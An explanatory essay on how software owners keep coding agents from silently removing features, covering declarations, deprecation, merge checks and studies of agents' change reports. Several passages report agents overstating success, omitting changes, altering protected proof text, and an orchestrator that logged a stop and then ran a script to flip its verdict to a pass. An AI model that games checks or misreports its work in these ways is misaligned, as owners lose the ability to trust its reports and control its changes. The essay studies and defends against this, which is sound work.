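OpenSpec's RENAMED heading only changes a requirement's title. An older set of OpenSpec instructions, for example, renames "Login" to "User Authentication". An agent that changes what users have to type has changed the behaviour, which RENAMED doesn't cover.

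An agent can also mislabel a change as a rename. If `--preview` prints only the number of files, the agent has removed one feature and added another. The owner can check for this by running the old test with the new name.

A changed default, such as `keep` going from 10 to 3, needs a declaration even though no entry disappears. The declaration should give the old value, the new value and a way to keep the old behaviour. OpenSpec's guide has an example of the first two, in which a session now expires after 15 minutes and a note gives the previous limit as 30 minutes.

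OpenSpec itself changed a default in version 2.1.0, released on 17 November 2026. When a user names the tools to set up in a new project, the set-up command now places the instructions for agents in a shared location on the user's computer instead of inside the project. Releasebot's copy of the release notes describes both behaviours and gives the option that restores the old one, which is the information a user with a set-up script needs. The notes do not call the change breaking, and the major version number stayed the same, so a user who relied on that number alone would have missed the change.

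An agent might rewrite `--exclude` so that it rejects patterns containing spaces. The flag would still work for most people, and a test with the pattern `*.tmp` would still pass. Semantic Versioning has no separate rule for narrowed inputs, but rejecting an input that used to work is an incompatible change if the public interface covered that input.

The agent will often regard the change as a fix, for example because patterns with spaces sometimes excluded the wrong files. Semantic Versioning defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects wrong behaviour, so the classification depends on the program's promised behaviour. If the entry covers patterns with spaces, the agent should declare the restriction, even if it had a good reason for it. If the entry reads only "leaves out files that match a pattern", the owner has to decide whether it covers them, and should record the decision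 in the entry so that the next agent doesn't face the same question.

**Unreachable features.** The careless tidy-up may leave the preview function in the code with no command that reaches it. An agent could then mistakenly report "no functionality removed". This is a removal because entries describe what users can do. A feature behind a switch that nobody can turn on also counts as removed. If the owner approves the removal, the agent should delete the leftover code too, since a later reader could mistake it for a working feature.

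Some user requests imply removals that they don't state. "Make `list` the only place to see waiting files" rules out `--dry-run`, and "Read all settings from the command line" probably rules out the settings file. The agent has some authority to make these removals, but it still has to name each affected entry because the owner may not have thought of them.

Other losses only look implied by the request. Suppose the owner asks for a different parsing library, and that library can't handle `--exclude` twice in one command. The agent could keep the feature by writing some extra code, so the request doesn't require the loss. The agent should state in the declaration that the feature can be kept and roughly what that would take. Otherwise the owner may approve the removal thinking it was unavoidable.

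### Asking first, declaring later or deprecating

An agent can declare a removal before it writes any code, in the finished pull request, or one or more releases before the removal takes effect.

Asking for approval before coding prevents wasted work. OpenSpec's older instructions let an agent fix a typo or restore specified behaviour directly, but require it to write a proposal for a breaking change, or when it is unsure whether a request needs one. It may not start on the code until someone has approved the proposal. SkillsMP's *Feature Development Skill*, a set of instructions for building features, applies a similar rule to every feature, however simple, and explicitly rejects the excuse that a task looked straightforward.

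This approach works only if the agent knows beforehand that its edit will remove something. The agent that tidied the option parser dropped `--dry-run` by oversight, so it would not have known to ask. Approval of a plan also doesn't cover removals that the plan leaves out. An agent working overnight has to stop until the owner wakes up or continue with another part of the task.

Declaring the removal in the pull request lets the agent finish its work first. The owner can judge the removal with the code at hand, and the agent can declare losses it discovered only while working. But the rest of the work may by then depend on the removal, so an owner who objects has to send everything back, and may accept a removal they would otherwise reject to avoid the delay. The agent can reduce this pressure by putting the removal in its own commit, which the owner can reject separately.

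The third approach is deprecation, in which the feature keeps working for a period but users see a warning that it will be removed. Semantic Versioning recommends updating the documentation and publishing at least one release with the deprecation before the release that removes the feature. For the backup program, version 2.5.0 would print a warning, and 3.0.0 would drop the flag. OpenSpec has deprecated some of its old commands this way. For example, `openspec change list` prints a warning that the command is deprecated, names the replacement, and then runs as before.

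A misplaced warning can itself break the feature. The entry for `--dry-run` promises an output of file paths, one per line, so a script that reads this output would treat a warning as another path. The warning should go to standard error, a second output channel that command-line programs have for such messages.

Before a planned removal, the feature's entry could have the status `deprecated` and a removal date. The feature must still work and its test must still pass during this period. Without a date, an agent may take "deprecated" as permission to delete the feature immediately.

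The one-release rule doesn't guarantee users much time. OpenSpec 1.17.0, released on 9 November 2026, included a notice that version 2.0 would remove a set of typed commands. Version 2.0.0 removed them on 11 November. The project had published a plan and told users which new command replaced each old one, but somebody who updates once a month would have lost the old commands without first installing the release that carried the notice. A notice period set in weeks or months protects such users better than one set in releases.

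Deprecation also takes the most work, because the owner has to maintain the old feature and its replacement side by side. It is worth the effort when people outside the project use the feature and the owner can't contact them. If a program has three users in one office, the owner can ask them instead. If a feature is dangerous, for example because it can destroy backups, the owner may have to remove it without notice.

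A reasonable policy combines these approaches. The agent asks before making any foreseeable removal that the request doesn't name, and it deprecates features that outsiders use. In every case, the declaration goes in the pull request, where the merge check can find it.

### What happens when someone uses a removed option

Some users will miss every announcement and type `--dry-run` after it has been removed. If the program ignores options it doesn't recognise, `run --dry-run` will start a real backup and copy thousands of files when the user wanted only a preview.

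The Feature Development Skill takes a safer approach. It no longer supports an option called `--from-investigation`, and its instructions tell the agent to stop with an error if a user types it. The error message names the document that records the removal and directs the user there for the migration path. The instructions also forbid the agent to treat the input as any other kind of request. The skill normally accepts plain text as the description of a new feature, so without this rule an agent might read the old option as part of one.

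The backup program could print this:

```text
Error: version 3.0.0 removed --dry-run.
To see the files waiting for backup, use: list
Details: docs/decisions/012-remove-dry-run.md
```

The program should also return a nonzero exit code so that scripts can detect the failure. A new test can replace the old one and check that using the option produces this error and copies nothing. The owner has to keep a few lines of code for an option that no longer exists, but anyone who still uses it will see the message. A coding agent that runs an old script will also see where to read why the owner removed the option.

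### Keeping the record when the decision changes

The document named in the error is a decision record, a short note of one decision and its reasons. If someone edits the record to match the owners' latest view, it no longer explains their earlier one. In OSTEON, Gholinejad's system for governing agents' work, each record has a number and a status of proposed, accepted or superseded. People and agents may amend an accepted record or replace it with a new one, but may not rewrite it.

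Suppose the owner removes `--dry-run` under record 12. A year later, users complain that `list` takes ten minutes on large folders, and the owner brings the flag back. The owner explains this in record 19, which supersedes record 12. Record 12 stays in place with a note that points to record 19, so an agent that finds it can see that it no longer applies and that `list` was meant to replace the flag but proved too slow. The restored flag gets a new entry in the inventory, and BK-04 remains as the history of the first version.

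OSTEON also covers conflicts that arise without anyone making a decision. If a merged change has contradicted an accepted record, the agent must raise the conflict by proposing an amendment or a new record. The equivalent for the inventory is an undeclared removal discovered months later. The owner can restore the flag or declare the removal late, giving the true date and stating that it was accidental. Gholinejad reports no measurements of whether OSTEON works, so the case for these records rests on reasoning alone.

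## Checking declarations against the diff before merging

A well-written declaration can still be incomplete, because the agent may have broken something else without noticing. The merge check therefore has to compare the declarations with both the inventory and the edited program.

### Four conditions

```text
B = the entries in force on the base branch
H = the entries in force on the agent's branch
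R = the entries that the pull request declares removed
M = the entries that the pull request declares modified

Accept the pull request only if:
1. B \ H = R
2. The entries in both B and H whose text differs are exactly those in M
3. Every entry in B outside R and M passes its base-branch tests
   when they run on the edited program
4. Someone other than the agent has approved R and M
```

An entry is in force if its status is `active` or `deprecated`, since a deprecated feature still has to work. `B \ H` means the entries in B but not in H, and the script matches entries by identifier. No published standard seems to contain these four conditions. They combine practices from existing systems, such as .NET's removal marks, litespec's rejection of removals without a target, and grading an edit with the old tests.

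The first condition fails if an entry disappears without a declaration, or if a declaration names an entry that was never there, such as `BK-40` typed instead of `BK-04`.

In the second condition, "text" covers every field, including the steps of the check and the names of the tests. The two sets must match exactly because the third condition exempts declared modifications from the old tests. If extra declarations were allowed, an agent could list `--exclude` under M without changing its entry, and nothing would test the flag. It is worth making an exception for deprecation, because an agent that only changes a status from `active` to `deprecated` has modified the entry, but the feature's old tests should still run.

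An entry with no tests passes the third condition automatically, so the script's report of untested entries matters here too.

To meet the fourth condition, someone other than the author must actually give the approval, not just be recorded as giving it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a twelve-week study of a startup that had begun to require a review by someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges after that, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. The approval should also lapse if the agent changes R or M afterwards. Buf, which makes tools for the data formats that programs use to communicate, has a similar review option for breaking changes. When it is on, a change that breaks the rules stays pending until an owner or administrator approves or rejects it, and the default version doesn't move forward in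 the meantime.

The script can check the first two conditions by comparing two short files, which takes almost no time, so it can do this before the tests run. It should check them on the result of merging the agent's branch into the current base branch. Otherwise, if somebody else added an entry for `--encrypt` while the agent was working, that entry would be in B but not in H, and the script would wrongly report it as removed.

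### Three edits to the backup program

As before, every entry in the backup program's inventory except exit code 2 has a test. In each of the three edits below, the agent declares nothing, so R and M are empty and there is nothing to approve under the fourth condition.

| The agent's edit | 1. Removals match | 2. Modifications match | 3. Old tests pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes `--dry-run`, its test and its entry | **No** | Yes | **No** | Rejected |
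| Deletes `--dry-run` and its test but leaves the entry | Yes | Yes | **No** | Rejected |
| Reverses the order in which `list` prints backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

After the first edit, `B \ H` contains `BK-04` and R contains nothing, so the first condition fails. The third condition also fails, because the script takes `test_dry_run` from the base branch, where it still exists. If the agent had instead deleted exit code 2 and its entry, which has no test, only the first condition would have failed.

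The second edit leaves the inventory unchanged, so the first two conditions hold. The old `test_dry_run` fails on the edited program because the program reports an unknown option. The conditions don't protect an entry that has no test. An agent can make the program return 0 instead of 2, leave the untested entry alone, and still meet every condition.

If the agent then completes a declaration for `BK-04`, that entry is in both `B \ H` and R. In that case, the script no longer runs the old test, and the pull request waits for the owner.

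The third edit gets through because the entry for `list` describes it as showing which backups exist, and its test makes two backups and confirms that both appear. As Hyrum's law predicts, some user's script may rely on the order, but the owner never promised it. If the owner decides after a complaint that the order matters, the owner can add an entry with its own test to protect it.

### Tools that detect breaking changes

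Tools that compare two versions of a program directly need no inventory, and they exist for many languages. But most of them compare interfaces, like the detector Ferdous and colleagues used, so they may not fully fill this gap.

AexPy does this for Python. It extracts the modules, classes, functions and parameters from two versions of a package, matches them up, and grades each difference by severity. If an edit removed `create_backup` or added a required parameter to it, AexPy would report the change. Python code often doesn't state what types a function accepts, so AexPy both loads the package to inspect it and analyses the source code.

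*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies and reports that AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes, with a precision of 93.5%. AexPy is a research prototype from 2022, and its developers seem to have stopped updating it around 2024, so projects that depend on it may have to maintain it themselves.

AexPy would also miss the reversed list. Chen and colleagues say it can't detect changes such as those in ordering or numerical precision, because the types stay the same. They found no method in any of the studies that reliably detects behaviour changes of this kind.

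**cargo-semver-checks** is a more actively maintained tool for Rust, whose package manager is Cargo. It applies a set of rules to the machine-readable descriptions that Rust's documentation tool generates for two versions of a project. The older version can be any revision in the project's history, according to cargo-semver-checks' *cargo semver checks*, so a merge check can use the base branch. The tool has 245 rules, according to the Rust Project's plan for 2026, *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*.

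The largest remaining group of misses involves basic changes of type. If a function accepted a whole number and now accepts text, almost every program that calls it will fail to compile, but the tool doesn't report the change. Some type changes are harmless, and the tool would need to duplicate much of the compiler's work to identify them. The developers plan to generate a small program that uses the function and check whether it compiles.

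Nowak and Gruevski (2023), in *Semver violations are common, better tooling is the answer*, checked a tool's reports of semver violations in 14,389 releases of popular Rust libraries. They did this with programs they call witnesses. A witness compiles with the old version of a library and fails with the new one, which proves that the change can break somebody's code. They confirmed 3,062 violations across 464 releases and rejected about 10,000 other reports as false or inconclusive.

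More than 6,000 of the discarded reports arose because the tool treated hidden items like any other public items. Rust developers sometimes have to make an item public for technical reasons, then hide it from the documentation to show that outsiders shouldn't rely on it. A witness doesn't help here, because a program that uses the hidden item does stop compiling. The tool lacked a record of whether anyone had promised to keep the item, which an inventory provides.

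The developers then made this fault a priority, and the largest remaining source of false alarms is items that one package takes from another and offers as its own. According to the maintainer's *cargo semver checks 2025 year in review*, their tests also run every rule on two identical copies of a program, where any report must be a false alarm. This has prevented about a dozen subtle bugs. The owner of the backup program could test the merge check the same way by submitting a pull request that changes nothing. If the check rejects it, the script or an unreliable test is at fault.

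**oasdiff** compares two descriptions of a web service written in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists the addresses other programs can send requests to, the data each address accepts and the responses it gives. The descriptions can come from files, web addresses or revisions of a project. Apidog's *How to Diff OpenAPI Specs and Block Breaking Changes in CI* explains that oasdiff sorts changes into those that will break programs that use the service, those that might, and those that are only informative. The owner chooses which level makes the merge check fail.

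oasdiff reads only descriptions, so it can't detect when a service no longer matches its own. The review service CodeRabbit doesn't run oasdiff at all when a pull request leaves the description unchanged. An agent could therefore delete the code behind an address, leave the description alone, and receive no warning. This is like the second edit to the backup program, but without an old test to catch it. Some tools avoid this problem by generating the description from the code, but Chen and colleagues note that one of them, AutoGuard, still misses a change in a response's structure if the status code stays the same.

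oasdiff does have a feature that the other two tools lack, because it can read a kind of declaration. According to oasdiff's *API Deprecation*, a developer can mark part of a service as deprecated and give a date for its removal. If it disappears on or after that date, oasdiff raises no warning, and if it disappears earlier, oasdiff reports a breaking change. Since the new description no longer contains the removed part, the date must come from the old one. An agent therefore can't announce a removal and carry it out in the same pull request. The developer can also set a minimum number of days between the two.

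Labels like these prevent false alarms only if the tool applies them correctly. Ecosyste.ms lists an issue report that oasdiff flagged the deletion of addresses marked as drafts or early experiments, which developers should be free to delete.

Detectors also raise false alarms about changes that break the interface without affecting anyone, because most report every incompatible change, whether or not any program uses the item. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) cites a study of Java libraries in which only 11.58% of updates contained breaking changes that affected programs using the libraries. Chen and colleagues describe tools that filter the reports by examining those programs, but the owner of the backup program can't examine scripts on users' computers.

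**Behaviour is harder to compare.** In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a project's own tests found 81% of the breaking changes that JavaScript developers had documented. In Java programs, tests found only 47% of the faults that researchers had planted in direct dependencies.

Recording what the program does, without deciding in advance what is right, catches more changes. The tool Gilesi records the inputs, results and errors of every call to a Java library while the tests run, then compares the recordings for two versions. It found 96% of planted changes in behaviour, compared with 89% for the tests alone. The backup program's owner could do something similar by running twenty typical commands on both versions and comparing what they print. That would expose the reversed list but also flag every reworded message, so any differences should go to the owner as questions rather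 than block the merge.

A detector's reports can be checked against the inventory in the same way. If a report matches an entry in R or M, the owner already knows about it. If it matches no entry, the owner either adds one or records that nothing is promised about the item, so the same question need not come up again.

Developers' own announcements are a poor substitute for these checks. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 296 library behaviour changes that broke compatibility, of which only 82 were documented. But 267 came with changes to the library's own tests. The old tests could have revealed most of these changes, which is a good reason to run them before accepting new ones.

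### A workflow that compares declared and actual changes

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow that makes this kind of comparison for files. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An orchestrator agent gives each task to an executor agent, along with a list of the files the executor may change.

Before a round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's main folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new record and compares the two. If a file that no completed task had listed has changed, the orchestrator must stop the round. Tasks list files rather than features, so an executor could break a feature inside a listed file without triggering the check.

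Abdo and Brom analysed the logs of nine pieces of work they had run themselves, in seven projects, in September and October 2026. Four were software and the rest were books, a research dossier and the paper itself. The orchestrator found undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Rounds that the check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronises files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
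| The orchestrator, making changes outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| A command for verifying a task, which rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| The executor, running a syntax check that nobody had asked for | 1 | 1 |

Most of the reports were therefore false alarms from an owner's point of view. The synchronisation program left temporary files, reset modification times and reverted a file that the project can rebuild. Comparing the files' contents would have avoided the alarms about modification times. The orchestrator made its three changes after the researchers requested or permitted them during the round, although one log entry for one of the changes mentions no request. The workflow had no way to add such requests to the declared tasks.

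The inventory check handles that last problem. If the owner tells the agent halfway through a task to drop `--exclude` too, the agent adds `BK-05` to R, and the owner approves the longer list at the end.

The 11 checks understate the number of undeclared changes. When Abdo and Brom read all 247 log entries, they found other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as declared. On at least three occasions, the orchestrator also took a new starting record that included changes made outside the tasks, so later checks couldn't find them. A merge check would have the same fault if it read B from the agent's branch.

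The rule about stopping fared worst. The orchestrator ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to continue, and it stopped in only four of the 11 cases. In one of the others, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict remained, but the work continued. Abdo and Brom suggest letting ordinary software run the check and enforce the stop, although they haven't tested this. They mention one such system, Claim Plane, where agents declare the changes they intend to make and the software blocks any undeclared change that passes through it.

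The executor left only one undeclared change in the folder, but every executor received a file list, so without a comparison it is unclear whether the lists helped. A pilot experiment that Abdo and Brom cite gives some reason to think they did. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request when the instructions ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope, but did in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

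### CAPRI: proofs that build and stay within their limits

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar check outside the model's control. The system uses a language model to repair proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Isabelle can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the theorem the model was given.

CAPRI therefore accepts a repair only if it passes two separate checks:

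**Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C)**

Here R is the original project (not the declared removals above), R′ is the edited project, and C is a contract that specifies the part the model may change. `Build` holds if Isabelle accepts the edited project. `Conforms` holds if every protected character is unchanged, the theorem is still there, and the model has used no forbidden commands, such as one that accepts a theorem without proof.

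`Build` depends only on the new version, like an ordinary merge check. `Conforms` and the first three conditions for the inventory also depend on the old version.

Woodcock and colleagues ran each of five workflows three times on each of twelve broken proofs, for 180 runs in total. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of them. The model stayed within its limits in 138 of those runs and changed protected text in the other six. In one of the six, it added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted text around the proof.

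An agent could do much the same to an inventory. If it can't get `--dry-run` to print every path, it might reword the entry to "prints the paths of some files" and adjust the test to match. The new test would pass, but the second condition would fail unless the agent declared the modification. If the agent did declare it, the owner would see the weaker wording next to the original.

All six violations came from the two workflows that let the model edit the whole file and gave it up to four attempts. Isabelle accepted 69 results from those workflows, so violations made up 8.7% of them. Another workflow, which let the model return only the body of the proof, had no violations and produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 and 32 for the two workflows with full access. The sample is small and comes from the researchers' own projects, so the 8.7% is weak evidence of how often violations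 occur elsewhere.

CAPRI's rule rejects even harmless reformatting outside the permitted part, because an exact boundary is easier to check than whether a change is minor. Ordinary software can't apply this rule to all of its code, since an agent asked to tidy the option parser has to be free to rewrite it. But the rule suits the inventory and the end-to-end tests, because an agent has no reason to change either outside R and M. The script can require those parts to match exactly and rely on the tests to check the rest of the code.

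## How accurately agents report their own changes

The merge check can show that a listed and tested feature has stopped working, whatever the agent wrote about it. For anything else, the owner depends on the agent's account. If an agent changes exit code 2, which has no test, or drops the unlisted `--verbose` flag, its description of the change may be the only warning. The owner also has to largely trust some parts of a declaration, such as the reason for a removal.

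### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. These came from the same collection that Ferdous and colleagues used, so the agents are well over a year old. Nobody could read that many pull requests closely, so the researchers gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

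**score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type**

The scope part checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The third checks whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. File types count most because they give the firmest evidence. For example, a description that mentions new tests is wrong if no test file changed.

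The researchers treated any score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch and found 406 such pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex and 0.4% for Devin. Claude Code's figure is based on only two mismatches in 220 pull requests. The task types with the highest rates were chores (4.0%) and refactoring (3.5%), which also had the most breaking changes by agents.

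The 1.7% leaves out many mismatches that the score misses. Two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The score flagged only 54.8% of the misaligned descriptions (its recall), and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. These rates correspond to 42 misaligned descriptions, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, plus 8 descriptions it flagged incorrectly.

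In the sample, 569 descriptions therefore passed the score check, and 19 of those (3.3%) were misaligned. If the same share held for every pull request that passed, the overall rate would be about 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the researchers balanced the sample across agents, task types and scores instead of drawing it at random. Partially aligned descriptions also count as aligned, so a description that omits one of ten changes might not count as a mismatch.

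The careless tidy-up would almost certainly pass, because none of the three parts of the score depends on whether the description mentions `--dry-run`. A description such as "Replaces repetitive option-parsing code with a table of options" would be true, reasonable in length, and free of references to unchanged files, and it would sound like refactoring.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partially or wholly misaligned descriptions by type of error. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text.

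Many of the false claims may come from unfinished work. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An empty diff wastes some of the owner's time but doesn't remove any features. False claims made up 74.0% of Copilot's errors, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of the Copilot pull requests that scored below the threshold.

Omissions are a bigger problem for an inventory. A reviewer who reads that an agent simplified the option parser has no particular reason to look for a missing flag. Omissions were also the most common error in refactoring, at 40.5%.

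Across all agents, reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers would reject unfinished work however the agent described it, and the score can't detect the subtle omissions they are most likely to miss, so this gap doesn't show that they usually notice an inaccurate description.

### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared the descriptions of merged pull requests with their diffs, using 24,014 pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They measured how many words each description shared with its diff. They also used two language models to convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close the lists were.

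| Average similarity between description and diff | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Meaning, according to CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Meaning, according to GraphCodeBERT | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Agents did slightly better on every measure, but text similarity is a poor test of accuracy. "Removes `--dry-run`" and "keeps `--dry-run`" are nearly identical, yet they contradict each other. A long, correct paragraph about `--exclude` would also resemble the tidy-up's diff, even if it didn't mention the flag that was removed.

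The comparison favours agents in two other ways. It covers only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the clear mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. People's pull requests also touched more files, so they were probably harder to summarise. The results suggest that agents' descriptions are at least as close to the subject as people's, but they don't show which group makes more false statements.

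### Reports that claim too much

An agent usually also reports to the user when it finishes a piece of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with records of what the agents had done. The data came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers agreed to publish these logs, which include the agents' commands and the results.

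The researchers drew 500 conversations at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher checked each report's claims against the earlier conversation and logs, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because it lacked a test.

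Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues' results for an automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. They caution that their figure describes the sampled reports and doesn't estimate the rate for the whole collection. The developers were also early adopters working on public projects.

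The 37.24% rate is far higher than the 1.7% for pull requests mainly because the two studies counted different things. Gong and colleagues gave each pull request description one rough score. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims and counted a report toward the 37.24% if even one claim was unfaithful. The reports they checked contained nearly six claims each on average.

Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. Users had challenged each of these claims, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The examples below apply the categories to the backup program. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

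| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Every option still works", when the agent has tried only `--exclude` |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All 40 tests passed", when only 39 ran |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | "The new parsing library can't support `--dry-run`", when it can |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "The final version passes the tests", when the tests ran on an earlier version |

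These shares describe only the errors that users noticed. If nobody notices that a flag is gone, nobody challenges the report.

In many of the cases, the agent had done real work but claimed a broader result than it had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show all the serious findings, but the search page still requested 100 results at a time. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

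After the careless tidy-up, an agent could make the same kind of mistake by running the remaining 39 tests and reporting that all existing behaviour is intact.

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state, with each claim, the version it applies to, the conditions they tested, the supporting record and anything they haven't checked. For example, a report on the tidy-up could read: "The 39 remaining tests pass on the final version. I deleted `test_dry_run` and have not checked exit code 2." The researchers haven't tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions.

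They also warn against rewarding agents merely for avoiding false claims, since an agent can do that by reporting less. For an inventory, omissions would be worse than false claims. An agent that writes only "Updated the option parser" has said nothing false, but the owner still doesn't know about the lost flag.

It is unclear whether agents are getting better at reporting their own changes accurately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions and 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Agents' inaccurate reports about their own work featured in 22.58% of these episodes. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent overall.

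The rise may also partly reflect the greater share of command-line sessions later in the period. Inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% with agents built into code editors. Within each group, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

### Asking another model to check

A second model could compare the agent's account with the diff before the owner reads either. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this with commit messages. They had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify messages from Apache project commits, for example by naming the wrong file, omitting a significant change or adding one that never happened. After filtering, they had 52,127 message-diff pairs, 19,967 of them inconsistent.

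Six open-weight models caught an average of 63.8% of the inconsistent messages, ranging from 22.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 85.1% for Kimi K2. They wrongly flagged about 14% of the accurate messages. The paper's summary gives the share caught as 85.95% instead of 63.8%, but the results for each type of mismatch show that the two figures were swapped.

Omitted changes are the type closest to an undeclared removal. The models caught 64% of them on average. Kimi K2 caught 84.7%, or 89.8% when the prompt listed the steps a human reviewer might take. But the benchmark has only 176 such cases, and its diffs average 36 lines. A rewrite of a whole option parser would give a model much more to search through.

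False reasons were the hardest to catch, with an average detection rate of 47%. One altered commit message gave better monitoring as the reason for removing a debugging line, when the real purpose was to fix a bug. The commit did remove the line, so the message looked right. This weakens checks on declarations, because the stated reason for a removal may be wrong even when everything else is accurate. A model can't determine from the diff alone whether a removed command was obsolete.

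Newer models are better at finding unfaithful claims when they have good instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra their four categories and the agent's logs. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 59.7% when they only asked it whether it could find any unfaithful claims. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgements of which claims were unfaithful.

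Their detector starts from the claims in the report, so it can't check `--dry-run` if the agent never mentions it. A checking model given the inventory can look for evidence about each of the six entries, including those the agent's report leaves out.

### How often people fail to announce breaking changes

People also leave breaking changes unannounced. The best evidence comes from software libraries that use Semantic Versioning. A release that breaks existing code without raising the first number in its version is in effect an undeclared breaking change.

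*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) analysed 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% followed semantic versioning. However, 20.1% of the releases that should have been backward compatible contained a breaking change, though this share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. For Go libraries, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) reports a share of 28.6%. The most common type of breaking change was the removal of a function, at 36.2%.

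Rust developers seem to do much better, with semantic versioning violations in only about one in 30 of the releases that Nowak and Gruevski checked. However, *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) reports that 173 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages had at least one violation.

These studies compare interfaces, so they miss changes in behaviour. *CratesBump* (2026) notes the same limitation in Rust's checkers. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (2022) also examined behaviour in 497 upgrades of popular Java libraries. It found breaking changes in 33.83% of releases meant only to fix bugs and 64.42% of those meant to add compatible features. The sample is small, and some of these libraries knowingly allow breaking changes in minor releases.

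Ochoa and colleagues found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries. But Chen and colleagues report that, in studies of several programming languages, developers also routinely delete public functions without first marking them as deprecated. They attribute the most common versioning violations to developers' own judgement about what to announce, and see no sign of malice.

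These rates aren't directly comparable to those for agents, because one release may combine hundreds of pull requests. But they show that a project can't solve the problem by having people write all the declarations.

### Whether agents mark their breaking changes

No published study seems to have measured how often agents mark breaking changes as breaking. The nearest evidence is about commit message format. In a random sample of 790 commits that developers made with Claude Code, *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that 513 (65%) followed Conventional Commits, a format that includes a mark for breaking changes.

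That appears to be higher than usual. In *ComBeautify*, Raj, Tandon and colleagues (2026) examined 20.76 million commits in 6,500 popular projects and found that 24.58% followed the format, as did 35.9% of those made in 2025. The two samples cover different projects, and some agents may have copied the style of the project they were working on. An agent can also follow the format perfectly and still leave out the mark.

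Missing marks could lead to wrong version numbers in many projects, because tools such as Release Please work out the next version from commit messages. Raj and colleagues count 13,789 projects that use Release Please.

Researchers could make a first estimate from existing data. Ferdous and colleagues detected potential breaking changes in 805 of the agents' file patches but didn't report whether the agents had announced them. Researchers could count how many of the commit messages for those patches mark a breaking change, leaving out projects that don't use the format. They would also have to read the rest of each pull request, since an agent may have described the break there in ordinary words.

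## Whether agents alter the inventory or its tests

An inaccurate pull request description misleads the people who review that request, but a false inventory entry does more damage because later agents and reviewers treat it as the record of what the program must do. No published study seems to have measured how often agents falsify a feature inventory. Studies of how often agents tamper with tests or report success they haven't achieved give an indirect idea of the risk.

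### Five ways a list becomes false

An edit is quiet if it makes the inventory easier to satisfy and the agent doesn't tell the owner. A diff doesn't show an agent's intentions, so the evidence has to come from the order of events in the agent's logs and from what the agent reported.

| What the agent does | Innocent explanation | Evidence of a quiet edit |
|---|---|---|
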